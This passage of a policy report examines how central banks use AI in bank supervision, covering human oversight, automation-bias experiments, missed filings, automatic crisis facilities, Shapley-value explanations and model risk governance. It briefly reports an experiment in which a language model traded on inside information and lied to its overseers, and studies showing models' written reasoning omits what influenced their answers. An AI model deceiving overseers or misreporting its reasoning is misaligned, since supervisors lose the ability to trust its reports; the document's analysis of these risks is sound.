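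Adrian also writes that AI may relieve skill shortages, which would matter most in these countries. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* argues that authorities there have both a need and an opportunity to use AI to strengthen supervision. An authority with a dozen examiners could gain a great deal from a tool that reads bank documents, and in the Federal Reserve's small trial the slowest analyst saved the most time. Off-the-shelf generative AI would spare such an authority much of the work of building a tool, but the authority would still have to do most of the checking, and it is the least able to notice when the tool is wrong.

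### Building capacity and borrowing it

The first of Adrian's two remedies, investing in supervisory capacity, is slow. World Bank staff found that the emerging-market authorities with more sophisticated generative AI tools had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. The SEACEN Centre recommends basic training for all staff and apprenticeships that pair policy teams with data scientists for several months. This seems wiser than relying on a few expensive specialists, because a bank can hire away a central bank's only machine-learning expert much more easily than it can hire away forty moderately skilled examiners. The examiners also already know what a troubled bank looks like, which a newly hired data scientist would have to learn.

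The second remedy is help from specialised outside institutions, which could be other central banks, international organisations, regional training centres, universities, consultancies or AI companies. Central Banking reports that a multi-year programme run by Germany's Bundesbank has strengthened expertise at central banks in the West Balkans, but leaves open whether African institutions and those of former Soviet states will respond equally well. Central banks can also pool their efforts. The SEACEN Centre suggests that its members share code, buy tools jointly and send mixed teams to review each other's AI systems.

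Commercial helpers bring the most serious conflicts of interest. A consultancy that built a bank's model for detecting money laundering and then built the supervisor's tool for testing such models would be testing its own work. It would also know what the supervisor looks for, which is valuable to its other clients. AI companies sell to both sides too. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of the authorities and 76% of the firms used OpenAI's models, and a supervisor may find it awkward to be strict about banks' dependence on a company it also relies on. Research can also come from an interested party. S&P Global, which studied the supervisors' "adoption gap", also issues credit ratings on banks.

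Public institutions have milder conflicts of interest. The SEACEN Centre suggests that its members could build skills through it, and the IMF recommends capacity building and is one of its main providers. Their advice may still be right, but a central bank should compare what they offer with other options, including doing less.

Outside help can also leave a central bank with less skill than before. If a contractor designs, runs and repairs a tool, the supervisor's staff learn only to read its results, and they can't replace the tool or judge a rival offer when the contract ends. They may also have to defend the tool before a sanctions committee, which was hard in the Languedoc case even though the tool, LUCIA, was the ACPR's own. Many central banks seem to see this danger. In the SEACEN survey, 14 institutions said that trustworthy AI requires prompts, data and training all to be in-house,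 a standard that is hard to meet when staff are short.

It would be more realistic for central banks to use outsiders mainly for help with lasting benefits, such as training, shared code and independent reviews. A central bank that buys a finished tool needs at least a few employees who can test it on cases with known answers and have the authority to reject it. The contract should also require the supplier to provide the documentation the bank would need to switch to another supplier.

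### Whether central banks are too slow

In June 2026 Agustín Carstens, the former head of the BIS, criticized central banks for lagging behind on AI. The Cambridge survey gives this criticism some support, since 40% of firms had reached an advanced stage, compared with 19% of authorities. However, 203 of the 352 firms were fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies). Among traditional institutions, which are closer to what most central banks supervise, 30% had reached that stage, so the lag is smaller but still real. The figures for richer and poorer countries also show that the criticism applies much more to some central banks than to others.

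A lag in adopting AI is only a problem if moving faster would have brought benefits, and firms report mixed results. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of firms said AI had increased their profits and 43% saw no change. Its value was hard to measure for 55% of firms and 63% of authorities. Central banks also have less room for error than private firms. A lender that wrongly rejects some applicants loses business, but a supervisor that wrongly accuses a bank may start a run on it. One respondent to the SEACEN survey objected to the word "barriers" and preferred to call secure infrastructure, skilled staff and sound evaluation preconditions for using AI responsibly. Supervisors quoted in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) similarly argued in November that AI should be built into strong data and governance structures.

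The OMFIF survey found that the central banks furthest along with AI were the most cautious about it. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) describes the worry of one such bank, which was that AI in trading could make buyers and sellers disappear within minutes in a crisis. That is a reason to watch traders' AI closely, and perhaps to have better tools for doing so, but it is not much of a reason for a central bank to delay its own use of AI.

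The best argument against waiting is that experience takes time to build. A central bank can experiment with AI well before it relies on the results, for example by running a document tool alongside its examiners for a year and counting what each misses. If it postpones the experiments too, it will lack the staff and evidence to decide later. At the pace the World Bank observed, an authority that starts in 2027 would have its more sophisticated tools between 2033 and 2035, though today's models should shorten the wait.

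## Should AI assist supervisors or decide for them?

Adrian's main principle for SupTech is that AI should augment supervisors' judgment, not replace it. He worries that people who rely too heavily on automated outputs will have blind spots when markets come under stress. The principle is vague enough to cover very different practices. An examiner might edit a chatbot's draft summary, or look only at the ten banks that a program ranks as riskiest. A person makes the final judgment in both cases, but the ranking program has much more influence over which problems the supervisor finds.

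### Four ways to divide the work

In *AI and financial stability* (2025), Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics uses the standard terms for three human roles. A human in the loop makes every decision with AI's help, a human on the loop watches the AI work and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results, and recommends mixing these roles according to the stakes. There is no separate term for overseeing AI that ranks items, as anomaly detectors do, so the table below uses four different categories.

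| Arrangement | Example | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting: AI drafts and a person decides | A document tool proposes an answer about a bank's exposures, and an examiner checks it | Every conclusion, if the examiner really checks |
| Ranking: AI ranks and a person reviews the top | A detector scores all banks' returns, and analysts investigate the highest scores | Conclusions about the flagged banks only |
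| Stoppable action: AI acts and a person can stop it | Software sends banks queries about odd figures unless an analyst cancels them within an hour | Whatever the analyst notices in time |
| Acting alone | A program opens an emergency lending facility when market indicators cross a threshold | The rules, in advance |

The last two examples are hypothetical, and the tools that central banks have described so far mostly draft or rank. Adrian's principle clearly allows drafting and seems to rule out a program that makes supervisory judgments alone. Ranking is harder to classify, because it looks like assistance when a person decides every case the program puts forward, but the program has in effect decided that the other banks need no attention this quarter. A program that acts unless someone cancels is acting alone if nobody has both the time and a reason to check.

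*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a bank-loan example to show what real control involves. The loan officer approves or overrides each of the AI's recommendations, controls when and how the bank uses the AI, and can pause it if the results look biased. Many supervisors could easily let their examiners override an AI, but letting them pause it is harder once a department has cut the staff who used to do the work by hand.

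One arrangement also tends to turn into another. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada predicted in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that AI would spread by stealth even at cautious authorities, because it saves money. Danielsson thinks the promise "We will always have a human in the loop" is usually not credible for the same reason. An authority therefore has to check periodically which arrangement it actually has.

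### Do models fail when conditions change?

Adrian doesn't set out a full argument for his principle, but it seems to depend on three premises: that models fail in unfamiliar conditions, that people can notice when this happens, and that accountability requires a person.

There is good reason to believe the premise about models, at least for tools that learn from past data. Danielsson estimates that financial crises occur once every 43 years, so nearly all the data describe ordinary times. Authorities also try to prevent a repeat after each crisis, so the next one tends to start somewhere else. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, call the result wrong-way risk. People come to trust AI because it does well on simple, repetitive tasks, and then rely on it for the rare decisions where it is least reliable.

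If depositors start leaving every bank at once, an anomaly detector that compares each bank with its own past will flag nearly all of them. Comparing banks with their peers will miss the problem because all the banks share it, so a supervisor can't use either method to decide which bank to visit first.

However, the premise doesn't show that people do better. Danielsson and Uthemann claim only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises, and human supervisors also learned from earlier crises. The premise is also weaker for routine work because, as Danielsson points out, the rules for individual banks are known and fairly stable, while the aims of policy for the whole system change with events. His description of AI as recognising patterns in historical data also fits an anomaly detector better than a current language model, which can often make sense of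 a contract it has never seen.

Language models create a different problem because banks use the same ones. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a supervisor who runs the same models as the firms will miss the same risks. A supervisor's job is to combine reports from many firms and find risks that no single firm can see. If the same model has overlooked a risk at every firm, all the reports will agree, and the supervisor may well take the agreement as confirmation that they are right.

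### Do people notice?

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who use an automated aid can make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Most experiments are better at measuring errors of commission.

The most useful recent experiment for supervisors is about courts. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles where the debtor hadn't responded. Someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, for example that a sworn declaration supports the balance claimed. The files average 55 pages, so the work is fairly similar to checking a bank's documents. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them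 to work with or without an AI tool, which judged each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements (a relative gain of 6.0%), and took 25.9% less time. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

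The results for faulty cases are more mixed. When a creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students with the tool caught 17 of 18 cases, compared with 11 without it. When the papers didn't properly support the debtor's address, students with the tool caught 12 of 19, compared with 13 without it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a tool can improve average accuracy without helping people find every kind of fault. The students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four.

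*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. Organisations only use AI that is very good at its task, so its errors are rare and hard to spot, and the paper cites evidence that people cannot make such systems more accurate. The Los Angeles results suggest this is too sweeping, at least when the tool makes checking easy by showing its sources.

The largest experiment on financial judgments found the opposite problem among bankers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a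 "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants' pay depended on how well the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task or how much money those applicants had returned in a lending game.

The professionals paid little attention to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the reverse of over-reliance. Yet the advice still changed the outcome, because professionals who somewhat favoured women without AI discriminated against them with the generic AI. A person can reject an AI's advice much of the time, feel independent of it, and still let its bias affect the overall results. The European Commission's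 EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

The stakes in that experiment were only a few euros, so it is limited evidence, but it fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Over-reliance was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Bank examiners are experts doing their real job, so they may be less prone to it.

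Examiners' working conditions may matter more than their expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. So if accepting an alert takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification, examiners will probably accept too many alerts.

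Stress could make this worse, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others. Habits can also change over time, as with the Kentucky judges mentioned in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A one-day experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an examiner in the third year of using a tool would rely on it during a bank run.

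The EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* points to a better one, having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This uses up some of the time the AI saves, so a supervisor might reserve it for judgments that could lead to a sanction or a closure. Explanations of the AI's output are less dependable. In *Credit where credit is due*, an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the effect of explanations on people's ability to judge AI-assisted credit decisions depended on the type of error.

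### Does accountability need a person?

*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, gives accountability as one purpose of human oversight, which puts people in charge of systems that have no liability of their own. Nor can an AI system be dismissed or lose a bonus. A bank that faces a sanction will also want to know who decided on it.

This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for what a tool does, but not to require a person to approve every output. A governor can be responsible for a rule that the central bank adopted in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and the people who run them remain responsible for the rules that trigger the halts.

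Human sign-off can also provide little oversight. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that a person may remain formally responsible while the system shapes where their attention goes and how confident they feel. An analyst who has four hours to clear 144 alerts has 100 seconds for each. If the analyst misses a failing bank, blaming them would be unfair and would not prevent the next mistake. The professionals in the lending and hiring experiment said they wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and guidance on when to override the AI. They were also unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. The accountable person therefore needs time, information and explicit permission to disagree, which in most organisations only senior managers can provide.

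### The filings nobody reviews

The points above apply to the cases a person looks at, but the cases no one looks at are the bigger problem, as an example shows. Suppose a supervisor receives 5,000 bank filings, 50 of them from troubled banks. A tool catches 90% of the troubled filings and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, so it produces 144 flags, of which 45 are real and 99 are false alarms. Now suppose that in a period of stress the tool catches only half of the troubled filings, because the trouble takes an unfamiliar form. The last column of the table below also assumes that stress doubles the number of troubled banks, which is a likely complication.

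| | Normal times | Stress | Stress with twice as many troubled banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled filings | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Troubled filings flagged | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| Sound filings flagged | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Total flags | 144 | 124 | 148 |
| Share of flags that are real | 31% | 20% | 34% |
| Troubled filings missed | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The 25 troubled filings that the tool misses under stress never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer could find only the other 25. The reviewer would see slightly fewer flags than usual and fewer real problems among them, and might reasonably conclude that banks were doing better.

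If the number of troubled banks doubles, the tool misses ten times as many of them as in normal times. Yet it seems to have improved, because it raises about the same number of flags and a slightly larger share of them are real. So checking flagged cases, however carefully, shows only how many flags are false, not how many troubled banks the tool has missed. If the supervisor retrains the tool on the cases its staff have reviewed, the new version will learn nothing about the banks the old one missed.

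The obvious remedy is to review a random sample of the filings that the tool did not flag, but missed cases are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 25 of the 4,876 unflagged filings are troubled, a random sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of including at least one. A sample of 500 has a 93% chance, but that is four times as many filings as the tool flagged. A supervisor could reduce the work by combining samples from several quarters, or by sampling large banks more heavily because their failure would do more harm. It should still draw part of the sample from all unflagged filings, not just those near the threshold, since a new kind of trouble may produce ordinary scores.

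Random review can uncover defects that earlier reviewers missed. Worledge and colleagues had several trained assistants examine each of 92 randomly sampled cases in which a creditor had asked for a default judgment. Six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court had reviewed all 92 by hand and rejected none for the requirements in question, so the example also shows that people can have blind spots even when they work without AI.

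Another remedy is parallel manual review, in which examiners assess some banks without seeing the tool's output. If they reviewed 1,000 filings and found ten troubled ones, of which the tool had flagged five, its catch rate would be about half. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate (the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths), and the review would miss problems that both the examiners and the tool overlook. But a fall in the catch rate from nine in ten to five in ten would be a clear reason to investigate.

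Many supervisors could run a parallel review with little extra work, because they already inspect banks on a regular cycle. Those inspections serve as a parallel review as long as the AI tool's scores don't determine which banks the inspectors visit. Letting AI set the whole inspection schedule is therefore risky, even though that looks like the most efficient use of it. Manual reviews also keep examiners in practice. Danielsson warns that automation can hollow out junior risk jobs in financial firms and so weaken oversight over time, and the same could happen at a supervisory agency.

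False alarms are also a problem, because people who get many of them often stop paying attention. Even in normal times, more than two-thirds of the flags in the example are false. If a supervisor lowers the threshold to catch more troubled banks, its analysts may take each flag less seriously.

### When there is no time for a committee

Danielsson and Uthemann agree that AI is unreliable in a crisis, but they think that relying on people to respond could make crises more likely and more severe. They start with the choice each bank faces after a shock, which is to stay (hold its assets or buy what others are selling) or run (sell and withdraw funding). Staying is better if the shock will pass, but if it turns into a crisis, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson uses the collapse of the investment firm Archegos as an example.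 Credit Suisse and Nomura reacted most slowly and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion, whereas Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank got out early with small losses.

AI systems that manage banks' cash would decide much faster whether to stay or run, and would tend to make the same choice because they watch each other's trades. Usually they would stay, and small shocks would fade sooner. But when they ran, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. A bank's AI would also consider how quickly the central bank was likely to help. If it expected help too late, it might run when it would otherwise have stayed, so a slow central bank could help cause a crisis.

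They propose that authorities get their own AI engines, probably by outsourcing to firms in their own country. Several authorities could train a common model by sharing its weights, the numbers it learns, without sharing confidential data. The engines would query the banks' systems directly, for example about what those systems would sell after a given fall in prices, to find the point at which many would sell at once. Finally, central banks would set up lending facilities that open automatically. In the simpler version, banks can borrow when market indicators reach a published threshold, under collateral rules fixed beforehand. In the more ambitious version, the central bank's AI tests possible interventions against the banks' systems and carries out the best one, "either automatically or with a human on-the-loop".

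The simpler version could work even if the central bank never lends any money. If trading systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, Danielsson argues, they gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in much the same way.

The case for urgency is still largely theoretical. It relies on a game-theoretic model in Danielsson (2024) and on analogies with earlier episodes such as the 1987 crash. Danielsson's own timeline also leaves people more time to act than the case for urgency suggests. Trades take milliseconds to seconds, but banks withdraw liquidity over minutes to hours, and margin calls (demands for more collateral) take hours to days. A committee that needs two days would be too slow for all of this, but a duty officer with the authority to activate a package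 that the committee approved months ago might need only ten minutes. A person could then stay involved in the decision for most of a crisis, though not for its first few minutes.

The proposals are also hard to reconcile with some of their authors' own warnings. Danielsson describes fixed, published rules as an unusually good target for AI, and a published threshold is such a rule. He also acknowledges that firms could game a poorly designed facility. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers, so a supervisor could not simply trust the answers that banks' systems give. In *The global financial system in 2026*, Danielsson (2026) warns that fighting every crisis leaves less capacity for the one that matters, yet an automatic facility would respond to every shock that crossed its threshold.

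Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) also list speed and excessive trust among the features of AI that could amplify risks to the financial system. To address these risks, they recommend competition and consumer protection policies, along with changes to the regulation and supervision of financial firms. These measures could make a fast crisis less likely, but a central bank would still need a plan in case one happened.

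Danielsson and Uthemann disagree with Adrian less than it first appears. Adrian's principle is about supervisory judgment, such as whether a bank is sound, and his article doesn't discuss who should release emergency cash. A facility that opens at a threshold doesn't need AI. People still exercise judgment when they choose the threshold, the collateral and the limits in advance. Whether central banks should bind themselves to such rules or keep their discretion is a much older question than AI. The real disagreement is over the more ambitious version, in which an AI selects and carries out an intervention and nobody can stop it. Wrong-way risk is a strong argument against that, since the AI would be making its most important decision in the conditions it had the least information about.

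For the simpler version, the disagreement is about whether acting wrongly or acting late does more harm. Suppose a trigger has a 0.1% chance of going off by mistake on any trading day. That is about one false alarm every four years, or roughly eleven for every real crisis if crises come once in 43 years. Eleven false alarms may be acceptable for a loan against good collateral, because banks repay the money and the central bank loses little. The same error rate would be intolerable for a program that closed banks, since a bank closed by mistake can't simply reopen the next morning.

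## Explaining, testing and accounting for a central bank's own models

Adrian asks for explainability requirements for SupTech but doesn't say what they should require. He has said more about firms' models, calling loan decisions by AI agents "a little bit black box" in The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) and describing the possible lack of explainability as a key challenge for supervisors. Supervisors have the same problem with their own tools, and will find it awkward to press a bank to explain its credit model if they can't explain the risk score they have given the bank.

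### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

Explainability requires an account of a model's output that is both true and usable. A printout of a neural network's weights is true, but an examiner can't use it. A fluent paragraph about a bank's weaknesses is easy to use, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

A central bank is transparent about a model if it discloses that it uses the model and for what purpose. The Federal Reserve's inventory does this for its anomaly detectors, but a bank can't learn from it why a detector flagged its last return. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough to follow, like a z-score, which an analyst can recalculate by hand. A supervisor with a few dozen banks and a handful of inputs should probably try something that simple first, because it needs no separate explanation and a complicated model may not be much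 more accurate with so little data. The neural network in LUCIA, the French supervisor's anti-money-laundering tool, is not interpretable, so inspectors need another way to explain its groupings.

Public authorities need explanations of AI output more than most users do because they have to justify their decisions. A company can usually drop a supplier without giving a reason, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies, including the ECB, to give reasons for their decisions. A bank that disagrees with an ECB supervisory decision can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review it, and can also challenge it in court. A model's score alone would do little to justify the decision in either place.

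However, a supervisor doesn't always have to explain how its software works to justify a decision. If a tool flags two filings in which a bank gives different figures for the same loan, an examiner can check both filings, and the discrepancy is the reason for any action. That is how the French sanctions committee could fine the Languedoc bank without requiring inspectors to explain how LUCIA worked.

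A risk score is different because nobody can look it up in a filing. If a supervisor demands more capital from a bank partly because of its score, the bank will want to know what drove the score. The supervisor shouldn't necessarily disclose everything, since a bank that knows the exact threshold for an alert can arrange its quarter-end figures to stay just below it. If the supervisor names the inputs that most affected the bank's score but withholds the full formula, the bank can contest the score without learning much that would help it manipulate the result.

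### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common way to find out which inputs drove a score. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players fairly. For a risk score, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the bank's score and a typical bank's.

Suppose a model uses three inputs to score banks from 0 to 100, with higher scores for riskier banks. The typical bank scores 20, with 3% bad loans, a capital ratio of 15% and deposits that grow by 1% a quarter. The bank under review scores 70, with 8% bad loans, a capital ratio of 11% and deposits that have just fallen by 7%. To divide the 50 extra points among the inputs, the supervisor runs the model on every combination of inputs, taking each one from either bank.

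| Inputs set to the reviewed bank's values (the rest typical) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Loans | 30 |
| Capital | 25 |
| Deposits | 35 |
| Loans and capital | 55 |
| Loans and deposits | 45 |
| Capital and deposits | 40 |
| All three | 70 |

Bad loans alone add 10 points and thin capital alone adds 5, but together they add 35, because a bank with little capital is badly placed to absorb losses on its loans. The other 20 points come from the combination, so it isn't obvious which input should get them. Shapley's solution is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds:

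φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in the set S have the reviewed bank's values, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other inputs, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. For loans, the calculation is

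1/3 × (30 − 20) + 1/6 × (55 − 25) + 1/6 × (45 − 35) + 1/3 × (70 − 40) = 20

Capital and deposits each get 15. The values add up to 50, the full difference between the two banks' scores. Loans and capital each get half of the 20 points they produce together. An examiner could tell the bank that its loans contributed most to its score.

Reducing the bank's bad loans to a typical share would lower its score by 30 points, from 70 to 40, because it would also remove the interaction between bad loans and capital. The bank might conclude from the Shapley values that the score would fall by only 20. Shapley values divide up the present score, and they can be a poor guide to what would change it. A bank that wants to know what to fix needs a counterfactual, such as "with a typical share of bad loans, your score would be 40".

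The values also depend on which banks the supervisor uses for comparison. If these are other small lenders whose capital is just as thin, the starting score is 25, loans add 30 points and deposits add 15. Capital no longer adds anything, even though the bank and the model haven't changed. The supervisor should therefore choose the comparison group before seeing the results and name it in the explanation.

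Real models are harder to explain this way. With 50 inputs there are about a quadrillion mixtures, so software estimates the Shapley values from a sample. Some mixtures also describe banks that could hardly exist, such as one that has lost half its deposits but still has plenty of cash, and the model's scores for them are little more than guesses. Shapley values also explain what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If it has wrongly learned that fast-growing banks are safe, the values will show quite accurately how much growth lowered the score.

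### Why language models are harder to explain

A language model processes a 300-page filing as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it has no short list of inputs. Removing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The output is usually text too, so there is no score to divide among the inputs. Developers can partly get around this by treating whole passages as inputs and measuring how likely the model is to answer "yes" to a fixed question. But the Federal Reserve's document tool passes 20 chunks of text to its model, so an exact Shapley calculation would take about a million runs for every answer. Leaving out one chunk at a time takes only 20 extra runs, but it misses any fact that appears in two chunks, because the answer stays the same when either one is missing.

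The reasons a model gives when asked may not match what produced its answer, though they usually sound sensible and are much easier to get. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

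In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than the reasoning that mentioned it. These models are old by now and newer ones may do better, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

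In supervision, the hint could be the examiner's prompt. If an examiner writes "I suspect this bank is overstating its capital", the model may produce the same conclusion because of that sentence, then support it with real passages from the filing. The authority can test for this by rerunning the tool with one change at a time, such as deleting the suspicion or replacing the bank's name. If the conclusion changes, the model's stated reasons were incomplete.

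For an individual decision, it is safer to rely on evidence that the tool found and an examiner has checked against the documents than on the model's account of its own reasoning. This works for a contradiction between two filings, but much less well for a broad judgment such as "management seems weak". That is a good reason not to use language models for such judgments when a sanction could follow.

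### Managing model risk

Even a perfect explanation of a model doesn't show that the model is good. Model risk is the risk of loss or wrong decisions because a model is faulty or is used where it does not fit. Supervisors have long expected banks to manage this risk. In 2011, for example, US regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have them validated by people with some independence from the developers. India's central bank has also drafted rules on model risk. A central bank can apply the same risk management cycle to its own tools in five stages.

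Oversight of a central bank's models starts with an inventory, because the bank can't test a model it doesn't know about. According to the World Bank's *From data to inference*, each tool's entry should explain the tool's purpose, its role in decisions, the kinds of personal data it handles and what it infers about individuals. To help manage model risk, the entry also needs a named owner, the supplier and the exact version.

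Next, the central bank rates each tool's risk by how much harm a wrong output could do and how likely someone is to catch the error first. A tool that suggests messages to banks about data errors would rate low, since a bank that gets a mistaken query will say so. A score used to decide which banks inspectors visit would rate high, because when inspectors wrongly skip a bank, nobody sees the problems they would have found.

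In independent validation, people who didn't build the tool, and whose bonuses don't depend on it, look for where it fails. For a risk score, they would test it on banks and years that its developers didn't use, including a crisis if the data go back far enough. They can also use Shapley values to check whether a model relies heavily on something irrelevant, such as the date on which a bank files its returns. For a document tool, validators need a set of questions with known answers. If the tool gets 90 out of 100 right, its true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%, so a small test can't distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. Validators should also ask each question several times, because a language model's answers can vary.

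After launch, the owner monitors the tool for drift, which means that the data or the relationships in them have moved away from those on which the model was built. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

eᵢ is the share of banks in score band i when the validators approved the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 70% of banks were in the low-risk band, 20% in the middle and 10% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07, or about 0.18. By the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a small change and anything above 0.25 a large one, so 0.18 calls for a closer look.

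The index doesn't show whether the model has stopped working or the banks have become riskier, a change the model is supposed to detect. For a supervisor with 40 banks, the whole shift is eight banks leaving the low-risk band, and an examiner could review those eight cases. Drift measures were designed for lenders with millions of customers and are less useful to most supervisors.

The last stage is retirement. A central bank should retire a tool when it fails validation, when something better replaces it or when nobody can maintain it, and should record the reason so that other authorities can learn from it. The bank also needs to keep the old model, its settings and the relevant data for as long as someone might appeal. In the Languedoc case, almost two years passed between the end of the inspection and the fine, and a language model may well be out of service after that long.

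### The BIS report's three lines and ten actions

The most detailed guidance on organising all this inside a central bank is BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, published in January 2025. A task force from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States wrote it. It covers central banks' own use of AI and not financial stability, so it fills in much of what is missing from Adrian's advice. The task force found no entirely new way to manage AI risks and recommended adapting the methods central banks already have.

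One of these is the three lines of defence, a standard way to separate people who take risks from people who check them. For the risk score, the first line would be the supervision department, which uses the score and is responsible for its errors. The second line would be the risk management department, which sets the rules and challenges the supervision department's assessment of the tool. The third line, internal audit, would independently check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

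The task force also proposed the ten actions below. The right-hand column adds an example of the proof an auditor could ask to see for each.

| Action | Possible proof |
|---|---|
| Establish an interdisciplinary AI committee, or give the job to an existing one | Minutes that show it delaying or refusing a tool |
| Define principles for responsible use | A definition of explainability that tells staff what to record |
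| Establish an AI framework and update existing guidance | The questions a department has to answer before it gets a new tool |
| Keep an inventory of AI tools | Entries that include general chatbots used by examiners |
| Map tools and stakeholders | A list of each tool's users, data providers and suppliers |
| Assess risks and controls in detail | An assessment dated before testing or launch |
| Monitor tools regularly | Reports to the committee on accuracy, bias and drift |
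| Report anomalies and incidents | A log of errors and their causes |
| Develop staff skills | Test results, as well as attendance lists |
| Keep reviewing the framework | Changes that followed an incident or a new kind of tool |

A central bank could carry out most of these actions on paper and be no safer. If a committee has never refused a proposal, probably nobody brought it the difficult ones or it had no real power to refuse them, though it may have seen only good proposals.

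The report has some gaps that matter for SupTech. The task force suggests rating AI projects by the sensitivity of the information they use and produce. This is sensible for preventing leaks, but a tool that reads only public news would get a low rating even if supervisors relied on it to decide which bank to worry about. The potential harm from a wrong answer needs a separate rating. The report is also unclear about who should validate the tools. It gives robustness testing and validation of outcomes to the first line, so developers or users would be checking their own tool. Elsewhere, it calls for a clear division between those people and model validators. It would make sense to put the validators in the second line. None of the ten actions covers retiring AI tools.

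The treatment of explainability is also uneven. The BIS report combines "explainable and transparent" into a single principle, although a central bank can easily be one without being the other. Its controls for generative AI include the instruction "Only use explicable AI outcomes". Read strictly, this would rule out nearly everything a language model writes. A more workable reading is that staff may use an output only if they can justify its content without referring to the model. They could then use the contradiction between two filings, but not the unsupported remark about weak management. This reading also fits the report's instruction to treat all AI results as drafts for a human expert to review.

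The report was published before AI agents were common, but its example of a document-reading tool that also has permission to delete documents is more relevant now. A supervisor that lets an agent search its files should check what else the agent can do there. The World Bank likewise recommends increasing safeguards as systems become able to act on what they infer.

### The policies central banks have

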